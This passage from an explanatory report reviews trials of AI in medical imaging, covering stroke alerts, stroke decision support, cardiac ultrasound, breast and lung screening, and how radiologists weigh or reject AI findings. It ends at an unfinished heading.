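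The readers had also seen the AI's marks before they called these X-rays normal, so better detection would not have helped if they dismissed what the AI found. They had reason to be sceptical, because the expert reviewers judged 5,783 of the AI's nodule marks false and only 1,306 correct on the X-rays with disagreements.

Some of the nodule marks that reviewers dismissed as false may still be useful. Of the X-rays with these marks, 150 (2.6 percent) came from patients later diagnosed with lung cancer, compared with 0.7 percent of X-rays in the same review on which neither the AI nor the reviewers found a nodule. Part of the difference may come from tumours that the reviewers classed as something other than a nodule. Woznitza and colleagues suggest combining the AI's findings with a patient's underlying risk of lung cancer, which might help identify which dismissed marks to follow up with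 a CT scan.

### Stroke alerts save minutes

Some strokes occur when a clot blocks a large artery supplying the brain. Specialists can remove the clot through a thin tube, usually inserted at the groin. This treatment, called thrombectomy, works better the sooner it starts.

In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested an alert system from the company Viz.ai at four Houston-area hospitals. The software checked CT scans for blocked arteries, usually returning a result within five minutes, and then sent an alert to the stroke team's phones. The team could view the scan and discuss the patient in a group chat in the same app.

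All four hospitals began without alerts and switched them on one at a time, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. The researchers chose the order at random, except that the main teaching hospital went last because it needed more time to prepare. This design helps separate the effect of the software from improvements that would have happened anyway.

The trial included 243 patients who had a thrombectomy. After adjustment for age, sex and stroke severity, patients reached treatment 11.2 minutes sooner with the alerts (95 percent confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2 minutes). Without the alerts, the median time from arrival to the start of the procedure was 100 minutes.

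The researchers could not show that patients recovered better. Ninety days after the stroke, 42 percent of patients in the alert group could live independently, compared with 32 percent in the other group, but chance could easily explain the difference. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.3, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 4.0, which includes both a large benefit and serious harm.

Deaths did differ significantly, at 13 percent with alerts and 31 percent without, but saving 11 minutes can hardly explain such a large difference. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues have no clear explanation. They note that fewer patients in the alert group had a blockage in the internal carotid artery or a serious brain haemorrhage after treatment, although neither difference was statistically significant.

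#### The AI or the group chat?

The hospitals received the AI alerts, the mobile image viewer and the group chat at the same time, so the trial can't show which of them saved the 11 minutes. Staff may also have worked faster because they knew colleagues could follow the case on their phones.

Ebirim, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Workflow improvements from automated large vessel occlusion detection algorithms*, used data from the same trial to study how staff used the app. Time to treatment fell by a further 2.6 minutes for each additional comment per patient, while the number of users per patient made no measurable difference. This suggests that communication accounted for part of the benefit, but the analysis covered only 101 patients at four hospitals, and well-organised teams may both write more messages and treat patients faster. A trial in which every hospital had the group chat but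 only some had AI alerts would better separate the effect of the alerts from that of the chat.

Other studies have found that faster readings do not always bring faster treatment. In *Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow*, the average time to a radiology report fell from about 31 to 22 minutes after a hospital introduced a different program, but patients did not receive treatment any sooner. The study was a before-and-after comparison in which only 105 patients had emergency treatment, so it could have missed a small improvement.

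*CATalyze-AI* studied two smaller hospitals that send patients elsewhere for thrombectomy. After the hospitals introduced AI, patients reached treatment about 31 minutes sooner, but the time from arrival to the transfer request barely changed. If the AI had saved time mainly by revealing the blockage earlier, most of the saving should have come before that request. Much of it must have come afterward, when a new ambulance procedure or a better-prepared receiving hospital could also have sped up treatment.

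### Fewer further strokes with AI and treatment advice

GOLDEN BRIDGE II, the Chinese trial, tested a system that also helped doctors decide what to do after a stroke. Zhang, Ding, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*, randomly assigned 38 hospitals to use the system and 39 to provide usual care. The trial enrolled 21,603 patients who arrived at hospital within seven days of an ischaemic stroke, the type caused by a blocked artery.

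Within three months, 2.9 percent of patients at the AI hospitals had a new vascular event (another stroke, a heart attack or a death from vascular disease), compared with 3.9 percent at the others. That is about one fewer patient with an event for every 95 treated. After a year, the rates were 4.0 and 5.5 percent. Both differences were statistically significant. Rates of bleeding, the main danger of drugs that prevent clots, did not differ significantly.

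This is good evidence that the whole package helped patients avoid further vascular events, but not that AI image reading did so. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *An AI-Based CDSS for Integrated Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists four functions of the system: marking damaged areas on brain MRI, classifying the type and cause of the stroke, alerting doctors to recommended early care, and advising them on how to prevent another stroke. The patients already had a stroke confirmed by a scan, so the trial didn't test whether AI could find strokes that doctors had missed.

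The image analysis may still have contributed. The pattern of damage on an MRI can suggest where a clot came from, and a clot from the heart often needs a different drug than one from a narrowed neck artery. To measure how much the image analysis contributed, the researchers would have needed a third group of hospitals with the treatment advice but without the image analysis. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe the system as a "multifaceted" intervention in *Rationale and design of the GOLDEN BRIDGE II*, and they planned the trial to test it as a whole.

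It is not clear how the package achieved such a large effect. Meglio (2024), in *AI-Based Support System Provides Significant Benefits to Stroke Care*, reports that the researchers checked whether patients received up to 13 recommended elements of care. Patients at the AI hospitals received 91.4 percent of the elements for which they were eligible, compared with 89.8 percent at the other hospitals. That difference of 1.6 percentage points seems small beside a 26 percent reduction in vascular events. The system may have improved care in ways that this measure doesn't capture, such as the choice of drug for a particular type of stroke.

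Differences between hospitals could also have contributed to the results. Neurologists at the AI hospitals worked intensively with the system for two weeks before enrolling patients, and they knew which group they were in. According to BMJ Group's *Offers a more efficient and scalable method for improving stroke care*, the researchers acknowledge that differences in patterns of care and in later outpatient treatment might have affected the results. The trial's funders included a technology company, Beijing Ande Yizhi Technology.

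The benefit did not extend to disability or deaths from all causes, where Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference. Early results that Meglio reported from a 2024 conference showed slightly more disability at the AI hospitals after three months (11.8 against 9.6 percent), though this could be due to chance. NeuroNews' *AI-based clinical decision support system reduces new vascular events and mortality* (2025) reported from a later conference that the system also reduced deaths, but the full paper does not support that claim.

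### Heart ultrasound: closer to a test of the reading alone

In a British trial of stress echocardiography, clinicians received an AI reading without treatment advice or a messaging system. Stress echocardiography uses ultrasound to show how well the heart muscle moves when it is working hard. Poor movement can be a sign of narrowed coronary arteries. The clinician may then refer the patient for angiography, an invasive test in which doctors inject dye into the arteries and take X-rays.

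The *PROTEUS* trial (2024) tested EchoGo Pro, software from the Oxford company Ultromics. The software showed clinicians whether a patient had a low or high probability of severe coronary artery disease, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence augmented decision making failed to show non-inferiority*. The clinicians still decided whom to refer. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* (Choi, Seyam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial randomised 2,341 patients at 20 NHS hospitals and followed up 2,213.

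Like MASAI, PROTEUS was a non-inferiority trial. It tested how well clinicians chose patients for angiography by comparing their referrals with evidence of severe coronary disease over the next six months. The AUC was 0.63 with AI and 0.55 without. According to Medicom, which publishes conference reports, the confidence interval for the difference had to stay above −0.05 to show non-inferiority, but it ran from −0.22 to 0.39.

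The result was slightly better with AI, but the interval is so wide that it allows for considerable harm or considerable benefit. *PROTEUS*, an account of the trial by the AI's developer, Ultromics, attributes the inconclusive result to a shortage of referrals. The researchers had expected clinicians to refer about 15 percent of patients for angiography, but only about 8 percent were referred.

Woodward (2023) described earlier reader studies in which the software improved clinicians' accuracy and confidence, but PROTEUS could not confirm that it improved their decisions about real patients. The trial suggested a possible benefit at hospitals that perform few of these scans. The European Society of Cardiology's *PROTEUS Trial suggests AI for heart scans may benefit decision making* (2024) put that finding in its headline, but a result from one part of a trial that missed its main goal is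 only a reason to do another trial. Two of the investigators founded Ultromics and own shares in it.

*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* isolated the effect of image reading more cleanly. About 3,500 heart scans were randomly assigned to either AI or a sonographer, the specialist who performs the ultrasound, for a first measurement of how much of its blood the heart pumps out with each beat. A cardiologist then checked the measurement without knowing its source. Cardiologists substantially changed 16.8 percent of the AI's measurements and 27.2 percent of the sonographers'. The AI also saved sonographers and cardiologists time. But the main outcome was how often cardiologists changed the first measurement, so the trial can't show whether a better one made any patient healthier.

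### When a faster or better reading can change an outcome

In stroke, treating patients a few minutes sooner probably helps each one only slightly, so the benefit is very hard to detect. *Time to Endovascular Treatment and Clinical Outcome in Acute Ischemic Stroke* followed 423 patients with a large blocked artery. Each 15-minute delay in treatment was associated with about 9 percent lower odds of living independently after 90 days. If the delay itself caused this, treating patients 11 minutes sooner would raise the odds by about 7 percent. In a group of 100 patients where 40 would otherwise have regained their independence, one or two more would do so.

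A trial would need about 26,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting such a difference. The Houston trial had 243, so its failure to find less disability is very weak evidence that the alerts didn't help. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* was also small for this purpose. Patients at primary stroke centres started thrombectomy 21 minutes sooner after their scan once the centres had AI, but recovery did not differ significantly among roughly 900 patients. Speed may also matter less when the clot is in a smaller branch. The study of delays found no clear link between time and recovery in those patients, although it included only 94 of them.

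For lung cancer, a more accurate reading could matter far more than a faster one. Patients typically waited 68 days longer for a diagnosis when only the AI flagged their X-ray as abnormal than when the report did too. If readers had acted on the AI's findings, some of those patients might have learned of their cancer weeks earlier. Few would have gained the full 68 days, because some of the tumours were probably too faint to recognise or not visible on the X-ray.

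Acting on more of the AI's marks would also have drawbacks. Giving a CT to every patient with a nodule mark that the LungIMPACT reviewers dismissed would have meant about 39 scans for each person later diagnosed with lung cancer, and doctors eventually found those cancers even without those scans. The extra scans would also join the queue that already delays diagnosis, so a hospital short of CT appointments could make other patients with suspected cancer wait longer.

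A correct and timely diagnosis helps little if it doesn't lead to better treatment. Ultromics suggests that clinicians in PROTEUS referred fewer patients for angiography because large trials had found that drugs alone worked about as well as invasive procedures. If a patient will take the same drugs whether or not angiography confirms a narrowed artery, a more accurate ultrasound reading may spare them an unnecessary test but is unlikely to lengthen their life.

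## When AI and physicians disagree, who is right and who prevails?

Physicians almost always make the final decision. They are usually right to reject the AI's extra flags, because most are false alarms, but some of the women whose flags they reject turn out to have cancer. In one British study, human reviewers overruled the AI on 2,307 women without cancer and 93 women with it.

When the question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a scan needs follow-up, there are four possibilities:

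| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | They agree on the correct answer | Following the AI corrects an error |
| AI wrong | Following the AI creates an error | They agree on the wrong answer |

Letting the AI override the physician helps only if the errors it corrects outweigh the new ones it creates. Suppose they disagree on 100 scans and the AI is right about 10 of them. If the AI always prevailed, it would correct 10 errors and create 90. If a reviewer instead checked all 100 scans and sided with the AI on 8 of the 10 it got right and 5 of the 90 it got wrong, that would correct 8 errors and create 5. The outcome therefore depends on the reviewer as well as the software.

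The two kinds of error also differ in importance. A screening programme might reasonably accept ten false alarms to find one more cancer, but perhaps not a hundred.

Researchers can rarely fill in the whole table, because people with a clear result usually have no further tests.

### Cancers that only the AI flagged

The German screening study PRAIM is the largest test of these disagreements on real patients. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 sites screened 463,094 women, 260,739 of them with AI. Eisemann and colleagues counted a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used the AI viewer, and for 59 percent of the group only one did.

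After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, a difference of 17.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 5.7 to 30.8 percent). Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it.

The result depends heavily on the adjustment. In the raw figures, the AI group had only 8 percent more cancers detected per 1,000 women and 16 percent more recalls. The researchers had to change their analysis plan because radiologists had used the AI viewer more often for scans tagged as normal. For other scans, some radiologists preferred their usual software, which could enlarge all four images at once and made it easier to share marks with colleagues who weren't using the AI viewer. Suspicious scans therefore tended to end up in the comparison group, which made AI look less effective than it was.

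To correct for this, the researchers balanced the two groups by the team of readers and by whether the AI had tagged the scan as normal. They then tested the method on a dummy intervention that should have had no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8 percent. But the correction treats all scans without a normal tag alike. Among those, 3.7 percent in the AI group were suspicious enough to trigger the safety net, compared with 3.3 percent in the other group. The AI group may therefore have kept slightly more of the most suspicious scans, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI. The gap could also come from differences between reader teams, which the researchers did adjust for. Vara, the maker of the software, funded the study and helped design and write it.

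The safety net gives more direct evidence about disagreements. The software rated 3,959 scans in the AI group as highly suspicious. It showed no alert for 1,726 of them because the radiologist using the viewer had already called the scan suspicious. Radiologists rejected 1,156 (52 percent) of the 2,233 alerts that it did show. Consensus conferences made the final decision on the rest, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or one for every 11 alerts shown and one for every 19 scans rated highly suspicious.

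Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers "would have been missed otherwise", but this is probably not true of all 204. In the study's public dataset, they count an alert as accepted if any of a woman's readers accepted it. Her other reader may have spotted the same cancer without help, in which case she would have gone to a consensus conference anyway. The alerts therefore added at most 204 cancers. About 30 percent of the 204 were in situ, compared with 19 percent of the other cancers in the AI group, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern for the cancers found through alerts.

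In the Aberdeen study, GEMINI, de Vries and colleagues hid the AI's output until routine double reading was complete. Two or three senior readers, who could see the AI's marks, then reviewed the scans that the AI had flagged but double reading had cleared, and made the final decision.

| | PRAIM (Germany) | GEMINI (Scotland) |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened with AI | 260,739 | 10,889 |
| Who had cleared the scan | At least one radiologist | The full double-reading process |
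| AI flags to reconsider | 2,233 (0.9% of women) | 1,345 (12.4% of women) |
| Women recalled as a result | 541 | 55 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 11 |
| Flags per cancer found | 11 | 122 |

The Scottish readers reviewed far more flags for each cancer found, partly because the AI used a much lower threshold and partly because double reading had already caught most of the visible cancers. If the AI had made the final decision in Aberdeen, the recall rate would have risen from about 4.5 to 17 percent. Human review kept the increase to half a percentage point and still found 11 cancers. Nobody knows how many more there were among the 1,290 women whose flags the reviewers rejected, because the researchers do not yet have three years of follow-up.

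The reviewers rejected most flags quickly, spending 30 seconds or less on 63 percent of the scans. In more than half of the rejections, they saw no notable change from the woman's earlier mammograms. In another 30 percent, the marked area looked benign. But three of the 11 cancers were among the scans reviewed in 30 seconds or less.

For four of the 11 women, one of the two human readers had also been right. These women had gone to arbitration during routine screening, which in Aberdeen happens when the readers disagree, so one reader had wanted to recall each of them. The arbitrator had decided against recall, but their cases were reviewed again because the AI flagged them.

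In a simulation, a higher threshold saved work by producing 896 flags instead of 1,345, and it still caught 10 of the 11 cancers. The other 449 flags had led to ten recalls and one cancer diagnosis.

#### What GEMINI did live

Only the extra review affected patients; the study's other 16 workflows were wholly or partly simulated. The extra review raised the number of cancers found from 106 to 117 (10.4 percent), but it also raised recalls by 11.3 percent and human readings by 6 percent.

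The University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* reports both an increase in detection during live use and a possible workload reduction of more than 30 percent. The workload reduction comes from the study's main workflow, which added a simulated step to the live review. In the simulation, the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader that a scan was normal. This would have cut human readings by up to 31 percent and left recalls almost unchanged. But first readers might read differently if the AI were the only check on them.

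The university also says that most of the additional cancers were "invasive and high grade". According to the paper, seven of the 11 were invasive, but only one of those seven was the highest grade. Three of the four in situ cancers were high-grade. The university's announcement gives the example of Yvonne Cook, an Aberdeen woman whom the service recalled after AI flagged her case.

### Cancers that the AI missed

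Radiologists in PRAIM also overrode the AI when it tagged scans as normal. They sent 8,032 women with such scans to a consensus conference, which recalled 1,905 of them. Of the women recalled, 20 had cancer, or about one in 95. When radiologists accepted a safety-net alert and the woman was recalled, more than one in three had cancer. Radiologists were therefore much less likely to be right when they objected to a normal tag, but screening would have missed those 20 cancers if they hadn't objected.

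The normal tag itself may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. The researchers also ran the software on the scans of women screened without AI, and radiologists had found 25 cancers among the 107,164 scans it rated as normal. At the same rate, they would have found about 36 among the 154,891 scans tagged as normal in the AI group, but they found 20.

Some radiologists may have looked less carefully at scans tagged normal. But a rough calculation suggests that chance could produce a gap this large, and radiologists may also have switched to their usual software when a scan worried them. They recalled slightly more of the normal-tagged women in the AI group than in the comparison group, which would be unexpected if they were simply trusting the tag.

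A smaller German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), gives a clearer count of which cancers the AI and the radiologists each caught. It added Transpara, the product used in MASAI, to the normal double reading of 15,356 women's mammograms. The two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If either of them or the AI flagged it, the two radiologists and a programme director reviewed the case together and decided whether to recall the woman. The screening found 115 cancers.

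| | At least one radiologist flagged it | Neither radiologist flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged it | 92 | 10 |
| AI did not flag it | 13 | Unknown |

If the AI had replaced both radiologists, screening would have detected 10 additional cancers but missed 13 that the radiologists found. Because the AI could only add cases for discussion, screening detected the 10 additional cancers without missing any of the 13. The panel had 861 more cases to discuss, and there were 149 more recalls, or about 15 for each additional cancer.

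The AI and the radiologists also missed different kinds of cancer. Nine of the 10 cancers that only the AI flagged were invasive, and all nine resembled luminal A, usually the slowest-growing subtype. The 13 that it missed included four triple-negative cancers, which tend to grow quickly and do not respond to several common breast cancer drugs. Finding four more slow-growing tumours would not make up for missing those four, even though the total detected would be the same. The AI flagged eight of the study's 12 triple-negative cancers, while an average single radiologist flagged about ten, but these numbers are too small to show that the AI is generally worse at detecting them.

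In one of the AI's 13 misses, the software gave the woman's mammogram the highest risk score, but because of a finding in the breast without the cancer, so flagging the right woman may not be enough. In LungIMPACT, the AI and the human readers also each missed cancers on chest X-rays. Only the AI had called the X-ray abnormal in 53 patients who had cancer, and only the human reader had in another 22.

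### What happens to the flags that physicians reject?

PRAIM and GEMINI can't yet show how many of the rejected AI flags were cancers. Warren and colleagues could investigate this because they used old NHS mammograms from women whose later health they already knew. They selected 50,000 women from two London screening centres and analysed 45,602, excluding the rest mainly because the AI could not process their scans. They compared the original pairs of human readers with pairs in which Google's AI replaced the second reader.

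Twenty-two present-day readers, working in pairs, settled the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. They could see the AI's marks and any earlier mammograms. Their decisions were final in the study but affected no patients.

Arbitration removed most of the AI's false alarms. The arbiters overruled it on 2,307 of 3,124 women without cancer, or 74 percent. They also overruled it on 93 women who did have cancer:

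| When the programme or a doctor found the cancer | Women on whom arbiters overruled the AI |
|---|---|
| At the original screening | 13 |
| Between screenings | 28 |
| At the next screening round | 52 |
| Total | 93 |

Warren and colleagues describe this as 93 out of 8,732 arbitrations. That total makes the problem look tiny because it includes 3,449 arbitrations that involved two human readers and no AI, and most of the others concerned women without cancer. A more useful measure is how often the arbiters rejected the AI when the woman had cancer.

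The published percentages imply that the AI flagged roughly 105 women whose cancers surfaced after the original screening, and that arbiters overruled it on 80 of them, or about three-quarters. Arbiters rejected its flags about as often for women without cancer. They were good at recognising the cancers that screening had originally found, but for the harder ones that surfaced later, they did little better than if they had accepted a quarter of the AI's flags at random.

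Arbitrators also dismissed many correct flags from human readers. When two humans read the scans, at least one flagged about 51 of the cancers that surfaced later, but only about 21 were still flagged after arbitration, so part of the loss comes from arbitration itself.

#### Were all 93 flags really correct?

The figure of 93 includes every woman with cancer whom the AI flagged and the arbiters cleared, whether or not the AI had marked the cancer itself. Experts had recorded the location of the cancer for 84 of them. The AI had marked only other places in 36 of these women. It had marked a cancer in the other 48, but in 24 of those it had also marked other places. An arbiter who sees nothing wrong at a marked spot may be right about that spot even though the woman has cancer elsewhere.

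The cancer may also have been too small to diagnose at the time. Of the 93 women, 52 were not diagnosed until the next round, about three years later. Even if they had been recalled, some might have been cleared after further tests and diagnosed no sooner.

Accepting every AI flag would have meant recalling the 93 women with these cancers, but also the 2,307 women without cancer, about 25 for each woman with it. The recall rate would have risen from 3.9 to about 9 percent. It would be better to help arbiters tell the correct flags from the false ones.

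Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration after an AI reading. The AI did not use earlier images, so the arbiters may have dismissed a finding because it had not changed or because they knew the software had not compared the scans. The AI also placed more than twice as many wrong marks on these women's scans as on those of all women with cancer (1.27 against 0.52 per woman), which may have distracted the arbiters. The arbiters saw no confidence scores for the marks. Warren and colleagues suggest adding such scores, using earlier images and giving readers feedback on how cases turned out.

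Familiarity with AI may also help, since only one of the 22 readers had used it before. In a survey after the study, 15 of 21 respondents said they "somewhat trusted" the tool, the second-lowest of five options.

#### Does a colleague's opinion count for more?

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 54,991 women, also used AI as a third reader, and it allows a comparison between flags from the AI and flags from radiologists. A panel of radiologists decided whom to recall. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports how often it did so, depending on who had flagged the mammogram:

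| Who flagged the mammogram | Share of women recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists, but not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI. But among the women it recalled, those flagged only by the AI were more than six times as likely to have cancer. The panel may have demanded stronger evidence before it accepted a flag from the AI.

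Another possible explanation is that the AI's flags were easier to sort, with many obvious false alarms and a few convincing cancers, while the radiologists' flags were mostly borderline. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many of the women the panel did not recall had cancer, but the interval cancer results were not yet available when AuntMinnie reported the study.

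The lack of an AI flag was also informative. When both radiologists flagged an exam but the AI did not, the panel recalled more than half of the women, and only one in 40 of those recalled had cancer. If the panel had given more weight to the AI's result, it might have spared many women without cancer a recall, at the risk of missing the few who had it.

### When physicians stop rejecting the AI's findings

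If physicians gradually reject fewer of the AI's findings, they may be learning when to trust it or they may be checking it less carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, observed this decline in rejections in the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. They studied 117,063 CT scans that 389 radiologists read at eight sites of a US hospital system between 2012 and 2024. The sites introduced AI between 2019 and 2022, and the researchers had its output for 53,880 scans.

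When the software detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue, displayed an orange alert and highlighted the suspicious area. For a typical radiologist, almost all alerts arrived after the scan was already open, so the software worked mostly as a second opinion. The radiologist made the final diagnosis.

Radiologists rejected about 30 percent of the AI's positive findings in the first year and about 12 percent by the second. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed in 2 to 3 percent of cases throughout.

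#### Why agreement is not accuracy

The radiologists and the AI agreed on 96.7 percent of the scans with AI output, but a program that called every scan clear would have agreed with the radiologists on about 89 percent.

The study also had no independent reference standard. It compared the AI's output with the radiologists' reports, and the radiologists could see that output before they signed the reports. A false alarm counted as an agreement if the radiologist accepted it and as a disagreement if the radiologist correctly rejected it. The researchers could therefore count how often the AI and the radiologists differed, but not how often either was right.

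Two imaginary hospitals show why the fall from 30 to 12 percent is hard to interpret. At each hospital, the AI reports a clot on 100 scans in the first year and on 100 similar scans in the second.

| | Hospital A: learning | Hospital B: deference |
|---|---|---|
| Scans that really show a clot | 88 | 70 |
| Rejected in first year | 12 false alarms and 18 real clots | 30 false alarms |
| Rejected in second year | 12 false alarms | 12 false alarms |
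| Radiologists' errors in first year | 18 | 0 |
| Radiologists' errors in second year | 0 | 18 |

Hospitals A and B report the same fall in rejections of AI findings, from 30 to 12 percent. At Hospital A, rejections fall because radiologists learn that the AI is usually right and stop dismissing real clots. At Hospital B, they fall because radiologists stop checking the AI's findings carefully, and 18 patients are diagnosed with clots they do not have. Those patients may then take blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding.

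Other changes could have contributed. The rate of diagnosis showed no clear change, although radiologists would have diagnosed about two more clots per 100 scans, a rise of roughly a fifth, if they had simply accepted more of the same kind of flags. Perhaps the AI raised fewer false alarms over time, or the mix of patients changed. The vendor improved the interface during the study, though Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the software's core functions stayed the same.

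The average also hides large differences between radiologists. Even after five years, some rejected about half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients were very different, they can't all have been right. But many radiologists read only a few of these scans a month and would have seen fewer than ten positive findings a year, so some of the extreme rates may be due to chance.

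Radiologists who looked at the AI's evidence for about a quarter of the alerts, by moving the cursor over its image, agreed with its positive findings 91 percent of the time. Agreement was about 81 percent both among those who rarely looked and among those who looked most often. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who rarely looked ignored the alerts and those who looked most often examined them critically. This is plausible, but the study can't show which group made better diagnoses.

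#### Can later scans or deaths settle it?

Some patients had another scan within 30 days, though it may not show who had been right about the first. When radiologists had rejected the AI's finding on the first scan, the AI and radiologists both found a clot on the second in 31 percent of cases and both found none in 65 percent. When only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot on the first scan, both found none on the second in 54 percent of cases.

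These results are weak evidence about the first scan. A clot can form within a month, or dissolve, especially if the patient is taking blood thinners. Only 3.8 percent of patients had a second scan, and doctors probably ordered it for those whose condition was unclear or getting worse. The percentages for rejected AI findings also appear to come from only about 26 patients.

After the hospitals introduced AI, deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3 to 5.1 percent, a difference too large for chance to explain easily. Deaths within a year went from 11.7 to 11.8 percent. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe death rates as "roughly unchanged", which is true only of the one-year rate.

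That doesn't mean the AI harmed anyone, but the death rates can't yet show that the growing agreement was safe either. The share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56 to 75 percent, so patients may have been sicker, and the period with AI included the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers plan to estimate the AI's own effect using the different starting dates at each site.

Experts could test this directly by re-reading a sample of the AI-positive scans from the first and second years without seeing the AI's output or the original report. If the radiologists had learned, they would have rejected fewer real clots in the second year, and if they had become too deferential, they would have accepted more false alarms.

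## Do radiologists make good use of AI's advice?

Radiologists use AI's advice, but they often give correct advice too little weight and sometimes follow wrong advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without an AI program's predictions. The program was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but on average its predictions did not significantly improve their diagnoses.

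### How to combine two opinions

Suppose 20 percent of patients sent for a chest X-ray have pneumonia. From one patient's X-ray, a radiologist estimates the chance of pneumonia at 50 percent, and an AI program estimates it at 80 percent. How much she should raise her estimate depends on how much of the AI's evidence is new to her, so averaging the two to get 65 percent could be wrong.

The calculation is easier with odds, the chance that the patient has the disease divided by the chance that he doesn't. The odds were 1 to 4 before anyone looked at the X-ray. They are 1 to 1 by the radiologist's estimate and 4 to 1 by the AI's, so the AI's evidence multiplied the starting odds by 16. If all of that evidence is new to the radiologist, she should multiply her own odds by 16 as well, which gives 16 to 1, or a 94 percent chance of disease.

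Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds), which lets them add evidence instead of multiplying it. If each doubling of the odds counts as one point, the starting odds are −2 points, the radiologist's estimate is 0 and the AI's is +2. The AI's evidence is the difference between −2 and +2, or 4 points.

But the radiologist and the AI have examined the same image. If both responded to the same white patch in the lung, she has already counted part of the AI's evidence. If the patch accounts for two of the AI's four points, she should add only the other two, which gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

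Agarwal and colleagues describe how radiologists depart from this ideal with a formula:

new log-odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (radiologist's own log-odds)

A radiologist who combines the evidence correctly has b and d both equal to 1, and counts only the AI evidence that is new to her. Automation neglect means giving the AI less weight than its accuracy warrants, so b is smaller than d. Automation bias means giving it too much weight, so b is larger than d, and the radiologist follows AI outputs she should have rejected. Double counting is a separate mistake, in which she counts AI evidence she already had, and she can make it even while giving the AI too little weight.

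| What the radiologist does with the AI's evidence | Points added | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 50% |
| Gives the new part half weight (automation neglect) | 1 | 67% |
| Adds the new part in full (correct) | 2 | 80% |
| Gives the new part one and a half times its weight (automation bias) | 3 | 89% |
| Counts the shared part twice | 4 | 94% |

A radiologist with automation neglect adjusts her assessment in the right direction after seeing the AI's advice, but not far enough. This wastes information, though Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that automation neglect alone can't make her perform worse than she would without AI.

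Double counting can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI in the example had given 33 percent instead of 80. That is higher than the 20 percent starting point, so if she treats it as independent evidence of pneumonia, she will raise her estimate above 50 percent. But if she and the AI were mostly judging the same patch, and the AI found it less suspicious than she did, she should probably lower her estimate.

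In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) worked out when the harm from double-counting shared evidence outweighs the benefit of the AI's new information. In their model, a person who double-counts still gains from AI when the two share little evidence. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person less accurate, and only a much better one helps. With a large overlap, showing the person the AI's output is never the best option, and the decision should go to whichever of the two is more accurate alone. This is theory, but radiologists and imaging software share most of their evidence because both work from the same scan.

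### The chest X-ray experiment

Agarwal and colleagues used 324 stored cases from Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists read some X-rays with no other information, some with the AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The AI, an academic program called CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It gave a probability for each finding but did not mark the image or use the clinical history. The reference standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

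The AI had an AUC of 0.85. The researchers calculated that ideally combining its predictions with a radiologist's own estimates would have raised the AUC to 0.88. Seeing the predictions narrowed the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by about 18 percent. But the radiologists got no closer to the specialists' opinion on average, and they took about 4 percent longer. Giving them the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 percent.

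AI's advice made little difference on average because its gains and losses nearly cancelled out. It helped when the AI gave a very low probability of disease or when the radiologist had been unsure. It did harm when the AI gave a middling probability or when the radiologist was already confident, usually correctly, that nothing was there.

Double counting explains this pattern well. In about a quarter of readings, a radiologist who double-counted would still have moved in the right direction without going too far. AI reduced the average error in these readings by 9.5 percentage points. In another 22.5 percent, double counting would have moved her in the wrong direction, and the error rose by 4.2 points. In the remaining half, she would have moved in the right direction but possibly too far, and the error rose by 3.2 points.

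The formula that best fitted the data gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and the radiologist's own opinion a weight of 0.88. The radiologists therefore showed strong automation neglect, meaning they gave the AI's evidence too little weight. They also treated that evidence as independent of their own, so they counted any overlap twice. The low weight didn't correct this double counting, because it shrinks every adjustment, including the correct ones, but doesn't reverse an adjustment in the wrong direction.

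The experiment tested only one form of advice, a bare probability, which is harder for a radiologist to check than a spot marked on the image. CheXpert also dates from 2019, and the study did not test whether longer practice with it would have helped. These differences may partly explain why radiologists did better with AI in the MASAI breast screening trial, where the software marked suspicious areas.

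#### Who gained

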